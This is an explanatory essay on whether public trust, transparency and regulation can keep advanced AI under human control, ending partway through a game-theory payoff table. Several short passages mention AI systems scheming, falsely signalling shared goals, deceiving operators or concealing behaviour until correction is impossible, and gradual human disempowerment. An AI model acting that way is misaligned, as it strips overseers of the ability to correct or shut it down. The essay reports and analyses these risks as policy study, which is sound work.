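# Whether public trust can serve as a safeguard for human control over advanced AI

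## The claim that public trust keeps humans in control

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is ordinary people's willingness to rely on AI systems, and on the companies and public bodies responsible for them, without checking everything they do. It matters to policy because a few companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose systems, and hardly anyone outside them can inspect the work. These companies include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Some technology executives and many of their critics think that developers depend on public consent and that this dependence helps keep advanced AI under human control. If they are right, public engagement, openness about risks and careful deployment are also safety measures. Sceptics reply that a company can keep operating despite widespread distrust if no law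 backs it up, and that people who trust developers tend to stop scrutinising them.

### What the terms mean

A driver who collects a car from a mechanic and goes home without looking at the brakes is trusting the mechanic. Whether the mechanic fitted the brakes properly doesn't depend on whether the driver, or anyone else in town, trusts the mechanic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry likewise distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. Trustworthiness here means the competence, honesty and reliability that would make trust deserved, whether or not anyone gives it.

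Those three standards come from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a briefing on corporations written with Bardrick, O'Neill argues that "more trust" is a foolish aim on its own. She gives the example of Bernie Madoff, who defrauded hundreds of investors of billions of dollars over almost two decades. Madoff's clients trusted him when mistrust would have been well placed.

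Philosophers also disagree about how much checking is compatible with trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes a case in which one person trusts another to drive straight home from work, then secretly follows the car the whole way. By the end, the follower is no longer trusting. But a parent who buys extra insurance before lending a teenager the car still trusts the teenager. This distinction matters for AI because people who invoke public trust usually also ask for disclosure and oversight. If the public checked every step of every model's development, it would be supervising developers and would have little need to trust them. But the public can coherently trust developers to work while keeping the power to stop them, which is closer to what the parent does in buying insurance.

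Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with actual trustworthiness. The idea comes from research on people who operate automated machinery, and human factors specialists have worked on it since the 1980s, according to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026). Operators misuse a machine they trust too much and leave a good one idle if they trust it too little. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires that the system's trustworthiness cause the trust. Someone who trusts every machine equally is right about the good ones only by luck. Researchers therefore test calibration by making a tool more or less trustworthy and watching whether its users change how much they rely on it. A questionnaire is not enough by itself because it measures only trust, and calibration is a relation between trust and capability, as *Exploring Trust Calibration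 in XAI* (2026) points out.

It also matters whom people trust and what they trust them to do. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of survey data on attitudes to AI, warns against treating trust in an AI system's competence, in technology companies and in government regulators as interchangeable. Much of the earlier literature assumed that people who trust institutions will also trust AI. The study cites Molina and Sundar (2024), who found that distrust of humans increased trust in AI under some conditions. Rising trust in AI could therefore mean that people have lost trust in the institutions that should oversee it.

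Human control is people's practical ability to direct, correct, restrict or shut down AI systems, and to hold developers to limits. People can have the ability to control the systems without the ability to hold developers to limits, or the reverse.

### Control over the system and control over the company

Control over an AI system is mostly an engineering matter of whether the system accepts correction and whether its operators can switch it off. Public control over the company that builds it is a political and legal matter of whether people outside the company can make it delay a release, admit inspectors or withdraw a product.

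In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote about future AI systems far more capable than human experts. They proposed an international authority, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear programmes, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Separately from this oversight, they listed the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe, which they called "an open research question".

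The public can press a company to spend more on safety research, hold back a model it does not understand, or let outsiders test it, but public opinion cannot supply the technical ability to make a model obey a shutdown command. The claim that trust keeps humans in control therefore concerns control over companies directly, and control over AI systems only through those companies. If a developer has already lost the ability to correct its own system, public control over the developer could only have helped earlier, by stopping it from building or releasing that system.

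Control by a government is also different from control by the public. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he wants checks on both. A state that took over a frontier developer would solve the problem of company power but leave the public no better off.

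### Four routes from trust to control

The strongest version of the claim combines four causal explanations of how public trust keeps humans in control. They rest on different assumptions, so evidence against one may not refute the others.

**Consent.** Developers behave well because they fear losing public acceptance. Writers on business call this acceptance a social licence, meaning the informal permission an industry needs to operate without obstruction. At Davos on 20 January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to use scarce energy to generate tokens (the small units of text that language models process) if the results did not improve health, education, public services and business (transcript in Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026).

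Executives rarely admit so openly that the public can withdraw its permission. But Nadella was talking about electricity and usefulness, and did not tie permission to safety. People who are pleased with what AI does for their hospitals might keep consenting while an AI laboratory cuts corners on testing.

This argument resembles an older one in philosophy. Russell Hardin held that people are trustworthy when their own interest in keeping a relationship going leads them to look after the other party's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the counterexample of a sexist employer who treats women on the staff well only to keep them around to daydream about. He looks after the interests whose neglect would make them leave, but ignores their interest in not being daydreamed about, which they cannot see him violating. A developer that depends on public consent similarly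 has an incentive to look after the kinds of safety that the public can see. For this dependence to work as a safeguard, unsafe conduct has to become visible, and the developer has to lose more from the resulting loss of consent than it gained from the conduct.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made a similar argument. According to Martin (2026) in *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*, Zuckerberg wrote that laboratories face "significant liability" for harm and that those that neglect alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, will fall behind. These incentives come from courts and markets. If they are strong enough, they would work even on a company that nobody trusted, so they are not evidence for the value of trust.

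Transparency means that developers disclose how they build, test and use their systems, and what has gone wrong, so that outsiders can find dangers and get them corrected. Amodei says Anthropic favored this approach in 2023 and 2024 because it expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take, and feared that detailed rules written too early would miss them. It expected disclosure to let scientists and the public watch the risks emerge and to give lawmakers evidence for writing precise laws. Amodei now thinks disclosure is insufficient and wants binding tests, though he was still calling for greater transparency across the industry in September 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026).

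Altman made a similar case at the same conference, using aviation as the model. According to a Chinese-language report by Zhao Ying, *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险*, he credited the safety of air travel to a culture of reporting accidents, accumulated experience and oversight by federal agencies, and called for an equally open culture of incident reporting in AI. The comparison is fair, but it depends a good deal on the federal agencies' oversight.

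O'Neill objects that transparency only puts material in the public domain. O'Neill and Bardrick warn in their briefing that people with less time or knowledge too often cannot access, understand or assess it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which grades AI governance arrangements, borrows a more precise test from the political scientist Mark Bovens, under which accountability needs information, a forum that can debate it, and a judgment with consequences. The paper rates accountability as strained where the information comes from the company's own reports, and as failing where no consequences can follow. So transparency can help keep humans in control only if disclosure is complete and honest enough to reveal a danger, and reaches someone who can understand it and make the developer act.

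In the engagement version of this claim, ordinary people learn about AI, argue over it and set limits that developers and governments then follow. OpenAI endorsed a strong form of this in 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight" and that the world's population should democratically decide the "bounds and defaults" for AI. They added that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

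Anthropic publishes the principles that it trains Claude to follow, and its researchers have tried drawing up such principles with public input. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) accepts that this experiment showed democratic input can work. But he denies that openness amounts to democratic authorisation, because no democratic body has the power to determine the principles. The company remains free to ignore the public's views. Public engagement can therefore keep humans in control only if somebody with power over AI adopts what the public decides and sticks to it when doing so becomes expensive.

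Institutions that people trust get the help they need to act. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), from O'Neill's BBC Reith Lectures, gives the example of wartime food shortages, which need not topple a government if people trust it and its rationing system. An AI regulator could similarly need engineers to disclose what they know, or millions of users to accept the sudden loss of a service they rely on. It would struggle to get this cooperation if people thought the AI companies controlled it.

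Advice to "build trust in AI" often has a purpose other than keeping humans in control. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, recommends working through institutions the public already trusts, partly because their endorsement legitimises the use of AI. It also recommends that transparency and accountability accompany the endorsement. But a hospital's good reputation can lead patients to accept a diagnostic system without giving anyone more power to correct it. Public cooperation supports human control only if people trust the institutions that restrain AI, and those institutions deserve that trust and use it to restrain AI.

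Developers try to earn trust through ethical deployment, which means releasing and using a system with safeguards, stated limits and attention to the people affected. Ethical deployment can contribute to any of the four routes but is not a separate route. Good conduct inside a company does not automatically earn trust outside it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that internal responsible-AI work is necessary but fragile, and that outsiders who must decide whether to adopt, regulate or rely on a system cannot treat it as a reliable signal. The paper proposes independent certification as a remedy. If nobody notices the care taken in a release, that care still protects people, but the protection comes from the company's own scruples and public trust adds nothing.

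### More trust, or the power to withhold it

Some people who discuss public trust in AI want the public to trust AI more, while others want the public to be able to refuse AI and have that refusal affect what happens.

Altman directly asked for the public's trust at Dreamforce, a business conference in San Francisco, on 15 September 2026. "The world should trust that we are going to do the right thing," he said, according to Martin, because the companies "feel the magnitude of this". He also agreed that the world was right to be afraid, and said that companies would "slow down or stop" if safety could not stay well ahead of capability. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the conference that no new laws were necessary. Three weeks later, as the industry signed a voluntary safety pact with the Trump administration, Altman said the world would have to accept some "bad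 things" done with AI, though not catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*).

Altman's argument at Dreamforce that companies could regulate themselves departs from OpenAI's 2023 plan, which called for inspections and strong public oversight. The change is not a complete reversal, since the 2023 plan also suggested voluntary commitments, but only as a first step towards an international authority with inspectors.

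There is a better argument for extending trust early than the one Altman made. Parents sometimes leave a teenager in charge of the house, half expecting trouble, because they hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this "therapeutic trust", and companies may respond to it in the same way. But the public may not be able to take power back from an AI company as easily as parents can take back the house keys.

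Other advocates of trust worry about what happens without it. In *Trust Is the Missing Ingredient in the AI Revolution*, a Newsweek opinion piece of December 2026, Leibner warns business leaders that a trust deficit could turn a historic opportunity into "resistance, wasted investment, and deeper division". Leibner wants leaders judged on sincerity, reliability, competence and caring, not trusted blindly. But under the consent route, resistance and wasted investment are what would discipline a developer. Nothing is lost if leaders prevent them by becoming more trustworthy, but preventing them by persuasion alone removes the safeguard.

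The clearest demand for a power to refuse came on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, released a one-sentence statement on superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it controllable, and until it had "strong public buy-in". Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time the institute published that month's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and, from opposite ends of American politics, Susan Rice and Steve Bannon.

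The statement requires both conditions, so a system would remain prohibited if scientists thought it uncontrollable or if the public did not want it. The signatories treat public consent as an additional requirement, not as evidence of safety or a substitute for technical control. In Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's Anthony Aguirre complains that nobody building these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". The statement does not name a body to decide whether public buy-in exists, or one to enforce the prohibition in the meantime. The signatories are demanding a power to withhold consent that does not yet exist.

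Amodei's position is harder to classify. In June 2026 he rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI has a "PR problem" and needs better marketing. He wrote that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real, and that public concern in response to honest disclosure is "democratic accountability working as it should". On this account, public worry acts as the safeguard, provided that it leads to constructive policy and does not turn into "formless anger and violence".

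In August, Amodei described the same public mood as a big problem. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote on X (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said that ordinary people do not trust companies, governments or the tech industry, and suspect all three of finding new ways to "screw them over". He thought the causes went back decades and that no advertising campaign would help, but that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he also used the post to promise honesty about risks and back rules to constrain the power of frontier companies.

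The two positions are compatible if Amodei wants people to stay worried about the technology but become less suspicious of everyone who handles it. It is not obvious that a public can do one without the other. A cancer drug, the proposed cure for distrust, would show that AI companies are competent and that their products do some good, which Nadella also thought would preserve the industry's permission. But it would give little evidence of whether Anthropic can control its next model. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*, an opinion piece by Benedict Collins, said more bluntly that AI has a crisis of trust "because it can't be trusted".

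Collins's reply shifts the argument from trust to trustworthiness, which some scholars think should have been the focus all along. Busuioc and Maggetti, in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, complain that the debate is full of proposals for raising citizens' trust, "often detached from considerations as to the actual trustworthiness of underlying systems", and attribute this to a desire to get people to accept and use the technology. The same standard applies to people who want the public to withhold trust. Withholding trust disciplines developers only if those who behave worse lose more of it. If people suspect every company equally, as Amodei says they do, a careful developer gains nothing over a careless one.

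## Arguments about trust, distrust and enforcement

If the public distrusts all AI companies equally, it needs some way to tell the careful ones from the careless ones. Several scholars conclude that ordinary people cannot do this without institutions that inspect and punish companies.

### Evidence of trustworthiness

In the 2013 talk *What we don't understand about trust*, O'Neill argues that people have to judge trustworthiness task by task. Someone may trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. O'Neill also argues that an institution cannot rebuild trust by its own efforts, because trust is something other people give. The institution can only behave well and offer evidence people can use. O'Neill concludes that the aim should be trustworthiness, together with usable evidence of it.

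Her example of usable evidence is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. This policy makes the shop vulnerable to its customers, and it would be unlikely to accept that if it expected them to be unhappy with the socks. An AI company could do something similar by accepting legal liability for accidents, or by giving outside inspectors the power to delay a release. A promise to do the right thing is much weaker evidence, because a careless company can make it just as easily.

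O'Neill's conclusion is hard to dispute, but it calls for evidence that is difficult to get. O'Neill points out in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy, since a fraud fails if everyone can detect it. Popularity is no substitute for evidence. 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can be wrong, whatever its advertiser says, and so can the millions of people who use a chatbot, few of whom know anything about how its developer tests new models. An AI company could also be perfectly honest and still be mistaken about whether its next system will accept correction, and evidence of the company's good character would not reveal the mistake.

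The argument does not support suspicion in general. O'Neill also describes parents in Britain and Germany who wrongly distrusted the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, and exposed their own and other people's children to measles. She proposes testing any system of accountability by whether it makes the institution behave better and whether it helps outsiders decide when to trust. She thinks that many existing systems fail at least one of these tests, and cites two or three decades in which accountability grew while polls reported falling trust. This trend is weak evidence, because trust may have fallen when scrutiny exposed real misconduct, as she partly allows, and because she said in the 2013 talk that polls over time gave little sign of a decline.

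### Mistaking a service for a friend

*AI and Trust*, a December 2023 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, distinguishes two attitudes that are both called trust. Asking a friend to take a parcel across town relies on interpersonal trust, which rests on knowing the friend's character and is sustained by morals and reputation. Paying the post office to take it relies on social trust, which is confidence that strangers will behave predictably. Laws and security technology sustain social trust, which is why it can extend to millions of people who will never meet.

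Schneier thinks that people regularly mistake companies for friends, and that companies encourage this with mascots and chatty social media accounts because they profit from it. He expects AI to make the problem worse, because a system that talks like a person and knows its user's moods will seem like a friend even though a profit-seeking company built and controls it. If it recommends a hotel, the user can't tell whether the hotel is the best choice or has paid the company a kickback. He concludes that the market will not produce trustworthy AI and that governments have to require it. He wants laws on safety and transparency, penalties large enough to change behaviour, and duties of loyalty like those that doctors and lawyers owe their clients.

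Krüger and Wilson (2022), in *The problem with trust*, give some support to the claim about motives. They reviewed publications on the use of AI in public and private services and found a tendency to treat trust as a commodity. They attribute this to the services' need for trusting users whose data they can collect on a large scale.

Schneier's division is less clear-cut than he suggests. He credits Uber's rules and technology with making rides with strangers safer, but that technology includes star ratings, which are a reputation system. So reputation can also make strangers behave well, if someone records their behavior and a bad record loses them business. Fear of losing public acceptance might therefore make AI developers behave well. But the public can't observe how a company tests a model before release the way a passenger can observe an Uber driver.

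He also complains that lawmakers, including those in the European Union, try to regulate AI systems instead of the people behind them. He repeated the criticism at a later event, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI and trust*. *The Legal Life of Trust* (Angel, 2026) describes the same shift in policy. Officials and executives speak of "trustworthy AI" as if software could earn trust, and they rely on audits, benchmarks and alignment techniques that examine the system's performance rather than the institution's behaviour. The worry is reasonable, since a company's current model could pass every test even if its managers would ignore a bad result on the next one.

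But penalties make a company careful only about what it can control, and somebody has to test the AI system to find out whether the company can control it. Schneier assumes that a human is always responsible for what an AI does, but concedes that this may change. For the most advanced systems, a regulator would need to examine both the company and the model.

### An authority that can examine and punish

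Bran Knowles of Lancaster University and John Richards of IBM make a more detailed case for enforcement. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, reason roughly as follows:

1. Most people do not choose AI systems. Other people use the systems on them, often without their knowledge.
2. People who distrust AI therefore can't punish its makers by taking their custom elsewhere.
3. They can't judge the systems one by one either, because they lack the expertise and there are too many systems.
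4. In complex societies, people cope with this by relying on a wider set of rules, and on somebody to punish those who break them.
5. So the public needs expert auditors with the resources to examine AI systems and the authority to enforce their decisions.

The fourth step draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens's work on how people come to trust institutions they cannot inspect. If rule-breakers go unpunished, the rules lose their legitimacy and people stop relying on them. Knowles and Richards want developers to document their systems for auditors, and want something like case law to build up about which systems failed and why. They also want authorities to announce when they withdraw a harmful system. They argue that explaining to the public how an AI system works could erode trust, because it suggests that individuals have to work out for themselves which systems are safe.

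The first premise is weaker than it was in 2021, but it still holds for the dangers most relevant to human control. Millions of people now knowingly choose a chatbot, and they can switch to a competitor if they dislike the company. But they choose mostly on what they can see, such as price and the quality of the answers, and the people who would suffer if a developer lost control of a model might never have been its customers. Heavy use of chatbots is also not good evidence that people trust developers. O'Neill observed in her Reith Lectures that where people can't opt out, we can learn little from their behaviour about whether they trust or mistrust. For example, an office worker whose employer installs an AI assistant may use it without trusting the company that made it.

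The authority itself may not deserve trust. Knowles and Richards note that the US congressional hearings on Facebook left the public doubting that legislators understood the technology well enough to regulate it. In Britain, 84% of the public fear that the government will put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when it regulates AI, according to Computing's *The age of mistrust, and why it's AI's biggest problem*. An ineffective regulator could do harm by reassuring people.

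Still, one regulator is easier to watch than thousands of AI systems. Journalists, courts and opposition parties already know how to scrutinise regulators, whose decisions leave a record they can criticise. Public scepticism may even help. In a game-theoretic model in *Trust AI regulation* (2025), effective regulation emerged when users based their trust on how well regulators performed, provided that regulating did not cost too much.

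### Why more trust is the wrong target

In *Worthy of Trust?*, the outline of a conference panel, Maggetti and Busuioc (2025) define "manufactured trust" as inflated trust that does not reflect the quality of the underlying system. This is the result if people start trusting AI more while the systems stay the same.

People can trust unsound AI systems or distrust sound ones. In *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Maggetti (2026) treats the first mismatch as the one that regulation must prevent.

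Suppose a campaign raises trust in all AI systems equally without improving any of them. Some people will start using sound systems that they had wrongly avoided, and others will stop checking unsound systems that they had rightly doubted. Whether the campaign does more good than harm depends on how common unsound systems are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If trusting an unsound system does 100 times as much harm as avoiding a sound one, the campaign does net harm once more than about one system in 100 is unsound. The ratio would be far higher for a system that could escape human control, so even a small chance that the system was unsound would make the campaign a mistake.

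The same reasoning counts against distrusting everything, because people would miss out on real benefits. Busuioc and Maggetti accept that unconditional distrust can undermine public services. Maggetti recommends "watchful trust", a term from research on regulators for trust combined with vigilant oversight. CORDIS's *Why healthy distrust is an essential component of democracy*, the EU's summary of a research project he took part in on trust in European regulation, reports relatively high trust in regulatory regimes. Maggetti does not think trust should be as high as possible. A "trust, but verify" attitude gives regulators an incentive to perform well, while blind trust can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency stops putting the public interest first.

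Even a technically excellent system can deserve distrust. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* that distrust can be justified when there is good reason to believe that someone is using a system against a person's interests. For example, an insurer could use AI to predict very accurately which customers will give up if it refuses their claims. Greater accuracy would give those customers more to fear from the system. Similarly, tests of a frontier model's reliability don't show what its owner intends to do with it.

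### How distrust can make trust reasonable

Elections, independent courts and the separation of powers all rest on the assumption that people in office may be incompetent or corrupt. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that citizens can trust a democratic government precisely because its founders built this suspicion into it. He called this the "paradox of democracy", as Laux (2023) recounts in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. The criminologist John Braithwaite gave the example of the jury, where twelve jurors are safer than one because some may be corruptible.

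People can trust an institution without trusting everyone in it if they believe that someone is checking. A defendant can trust a jury without believing that every juror is honest, as long as the defendant believes that those checks would probably keep a dishonest juror from changing the verdict. Airline passengers rely on aircraft inspectors in much the same way. *Regulation and trust* (2026), the introduction to a collection of research on regulators, reports that regulation and trust often complement or even reinforce each other.

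Laux applies the idea to the people who oversee AI systems. The EU's AI Act, still a draft when he wrote, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Research suggests that human overseers often do the job badly, sometimes accepting the system's advice too readily and sometimes ignoring good advice. An overseer who checks nothing can do harm, because people tend at first to trust a system more when they hear that a human is involved.

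Laux proposes six principles for human oversight, which assume that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. Anyone who introduces oversight should have evidence that it works. Auditors should rotate so that they don't depend on one client. Important decisions should require more than one person, and no oversight body should hold all the power. People harmed by a decision should be able to appeal or go to court. The public should be able to see how the oversight works.

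These principles can conflict. An auditor who rotates out takes their expertise with them. The draft Act required two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, which makes corruption harder, but Laux thinks two people are almost always too few to improve a judgment by pooling their views. Larger groups might do better, or their members might amplify each other's errors. He expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives but is less certain about their effect on competence, which he thinks rotation could reduce.

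Checks of this kind can stop a dishonest inspector from selling a favourable report, but they cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. This is a serious limitation for advanced AI, because if the science of testing very capable systems is poor, several independent inspectors may all be honest and still wrong.

Heavy checking can also distort the work it is meant to protect. A midwife told O'Neill that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill said that schools judged on exam results have reason to choose an easier syllabus. An AI developer that had to pass a fixed set of safety tests would similarly have reason to train its models to pass them. O'Neill also doubted that anyone could settle the question of who guards the guardians, since every guarantee depends on someone whom others have to trust.

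Institutionalised distrust does not remove the need for trustworthy guardians, but it can have them watch each other. Courts can review regulators, regulators can inspect companies, and journalists can report on all of them. No single guardian then has to be fully trustworthy, though the arrangement fails if too many of them fail at once.

### Punishment after the harm

All of these arguments assume that people can find out about misconduct and then do something about it. A restaurant that poisons its customers loses business and perhaps its licence, which makes later diners safer. If a developer lost control of an AI system and nobody could regain it, withdrawing trust afterwards might not help. Fear of punishment might still make companies careful beforehand. But a company that underestimates the danger will also underestimate the punishment, and no court can make it pay more than it owns.

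The best reply is that smaller failures will probably come first. A system might break out of a test or deceive its operators while people can still shut it down, and the alarm could lead to stricter rules before an irreversible failure. This is plausible, but it requires outsiders to hear about the incident, recognise it as a sign of something worse, and act before the next generation of systems arrives. Maggetti cites research from 2024 in which AI systems schemed or falsely signalled that they shared human objectives. Those findings were useful warnings because researchers caught the behaviour, but a more capable system might conceal it until people could no longer correct it.

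Warnings also have little effect unless someone has the power to act on them. Maggetti illustrates this with the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, in which operators disabled automatic shutdown circuits to keep them from interfering with a test. He imagines that the plant also had an AI monitor that could detect danger but only give advice. The monitor raises the alarm, the supervising engineer has it silenced, and the reactor still explodes. Maggetti infers that some automated safety systems might need the authority to overrule people, which is awkward for anyone who wants humans in control. Similarly, a regulator that could publish warnings about a model but not stop its release would be as powerless as the imagined monitor.

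Maggetti's companion case is the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a computer report of incoming American missiles. His general rule is to allocate authority according to which error would do more harm. Humans should keep the final say where acting on a false alarm would be catastrophic, and automatic shutdown should prevail where failing to act would be catastrophic. For the release of a frontier model, the rule favours delay whenever the possible accident is irreversible, although delay would also harm people waiting for a new medicine.

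The objection that enforcement comes too late is therefore strong against punishment after the event but much weaker against a requirement to get permission first. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that Schneier has called for regulators with the power to act before harm occurs. Such a system would also need public trust, because voters would have to accept the burden of preventing harm that has not happened yet. They are unlikely to do so unless they believe the scientists and inspectors who warn them about it.

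### Rivals abroad

If public pressure makes AI companies in one country slow down, companies in other countries can carry on and may attract their customers and staff. Governments respond more to public pressure where the press is free and elections are real. Withdrawing consent could therefore restrain the developers most open to scrutiny and leave others in the lead. If the danger crosses borders, the public that objected may be hardly any safer.

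Within one country, legislation solves much of this problem. Unlike a boycott, which hurts a single company, a law binds all domestic competitors at once, so none of them falls behind the others by complying. A country with a large market can also influence foreign companies by setting conditions on what they sell there. Laux thought in 2023 that the EU's AI Act might become a global standard. But conditions on sales give a government little control over a model that a foreign company uses only internally, or that a foreign army builds for itself.

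Controlling those systems would take an agreement between governments, and institutionalised distrust suits rival governments well. They can accept inspections without trusting each other, because inspections are meant to catch cheating. OpenAI's founders proposed roughly this kind of inspection authority in 2023. Such an authority could work only if its inspectors could detect a forbidden project before the cheating state gained a decisive advantage.

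The governments would also have to want the agreement. Public concern could push democratic leaders to negotiate. Authoritarian leaders might join because they fear losing control of AI themselves, but then public consent would have played no part in their decision.

The objection that rivalry keeps companies from slowing down is serious, but it is also convenient for them. Each company can point to its competitors as a reason not to slow down, including competitors that would have slowed down if it had. A company that really saw competition as the obstacle would have good reason to support rules that bound everyone.

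### People with less to withhold

The consent argument also assumes that companies and governments depend on the public. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could erode that dependence without any sudden loss of control. Economies and states serve human interests partly because they run on human effort. Companies need people to work and buy things, and governments need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Strikes, boycotts and protests get much of their force from this dependence.

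As AI systems take over more work, institutions depend less on people. Each replacement may look sensible because the AI is cheaper or better at the task. Kulveit and colleagues expect the resulting losses of human influence to reinforce one another. People who lose economic power, for example, also lose some of their ability to influence the laws that might have protected it. If they are right, public consent is a temporary safeguard, and it would be weakest when AI systems were most capable.

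Political rights don't depend directly on economic usefulness. Retired people in democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court their votes. But human officials count those votes, and human soldiers would have to enforce a decision to ignore them. Both groups can refuse to obey. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI could replace human workers, and this argument applies to these officials and soldiers too.

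A better reply is that the public should use its leverage while it still has it. Voters could press for a licensing authority with secure funding, courts that hear claims against developers, and laws that reserve certain offices for humans. Braithwaite's example of the jury suggests why the last measure might matter. Jurors protect a defendant because they are separate people, any of whom may refuse to go along with the rest. If twelve copies of the same AI model replaced them, the copies would tend to share the same faults, and whoever controlled the model could control the verdict.

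Schneier also suggests that universities, non-profit groups or governments build public AI models that are accountable to political institutions as well as to the market. These would give people some access to AI that did not depend on a company's goodwill, but they would do less for workers who had lost their bargaining power.

In a democracy, all of these measures need public support to become law and to survive. Schneier says that corporations regularly lobby for favourable changes in the law, and a later government could repeal an AI law or cut the regulator's budget. The sceptics are right that trust is little protection without enforcement, but to get enforcement, people would have to distrust developers enough to want inspectors, and trust the inspectors enough to pay for them and accept their rulings. The demand seems to exist in Britain, where 81% of people support an independent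 AI regulator with important powers, according to Computing. It is less clear that they would trust the government to create one that was truly independent.

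## Mathematical models of trusting and checking

If the public pays inspectors to watch AI developers, people may still have to do some checking themselves. How much depends on factors such as the cost of a check, the size of the penalties and how many other people are checking. Several research groups have studied these trade-offs with evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics in which players copy whichever behaviour has been most successful. The researchers chose illustrative numbers instead of measuring real companies, so their models can't predict what OpenAI or its users will do. The models are more useful for testing whether an argument about trust is consistent and for identifying its assumptions.

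### Trust as reduced checking

Game theorists have often measured trust by how far people cooperate. In the standard "trust game", one player hands money to another, who may return a share of it or keep it all, and the amount handed over counts as trust. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, object that this confuses trust with one of its effects. They define trust as reduced monitoring, so that people trust a partner when they stop spending resources, such as money or time, to find out what the partner has done. A shopper, for example, spends time examining a handbag to see whether it is fake.

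Researchers can measure trust by counting how often someone checks, without asking how they feel. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) does this with language models. It compares how often an AI agent pays to verify what its partner tells it with how often the same agent does so when it remembers nothing from earlier games. This baseline is necessary because some models are much more cautious than others. An agent that verifies less once it remembers a reliable partner has come to trust that partner.

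The approach goes back to *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), which studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better in any one round by cheating. Perret and colleagues extend the approach to other games. Their trusting player checks every round until the partner has a good record, typically three more honest rounds than dishonest ones. The player then checks only about one round in four, but returns to checking every round if it catches the partner cheating.

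Trust of this kind made cooperation more common where the temptation to cheat was strong, because trusting players no longer gave up some of their payoff to check every round. But when Perret and colleagues had trusting players check one round in 25 instead of one in four, cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma and rose in games where the players' interests were less opposed. How much checking people can safely give up therefore depends on how much the other side stands to gain by cheating, and an AI developer racing its competitors may stand to gain a lot.

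### A game between users and developers

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to AI. In its model, a user and a developer interact repeatedly, for ten rounds in most calculations. The developer makes either safe AI, which costs more, or unsafe AI, which may bring a penalty. The user decides whether to adopt the product and whether to pay for checks, which could mean verifying a chatbot's answers or finding out how auditors rated the system.

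Users follow one of five strategies. Some always adopt and never check, and some never adopt. Constant checkers try the product once, check it each round, and keep using it only while the developer is safe. Cautious trusters begin in the same way but, after three safe rounds in a row, keep adopting and check only a quarter of the time. The last group stops adopting after three unsafe rounds and then checks only a quarter of the time whether the developer has improved.

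The table gives the average payoff per round, in slightly simplified notation. A safe product is worth *b* to the user and an unsafe one does harm *h*. The developer gains *g* when a user adopts the product, pays *c* for safety and pays a penalty *v* for selling an unsafe product. Each check costs *k*, there are *r* rounds, and *s* is the share of rounds in which an occasional checker checks.

| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe developer | User's payoff, unsafe developer | Safe developer's payoff | Unsafe developer's payoff |
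|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts | b | −h | g − c | g − v |
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 | −c | 0 |
| Checks every round | b − k | −h/r − k | g − c | (g − v)/r |
| Trusts after a good record | b − sk | −h/r − k | g − c | (g − v)/r |
| Gives up after a bad record | b − k | −h/r − sk | g − c | (g − v)/r |

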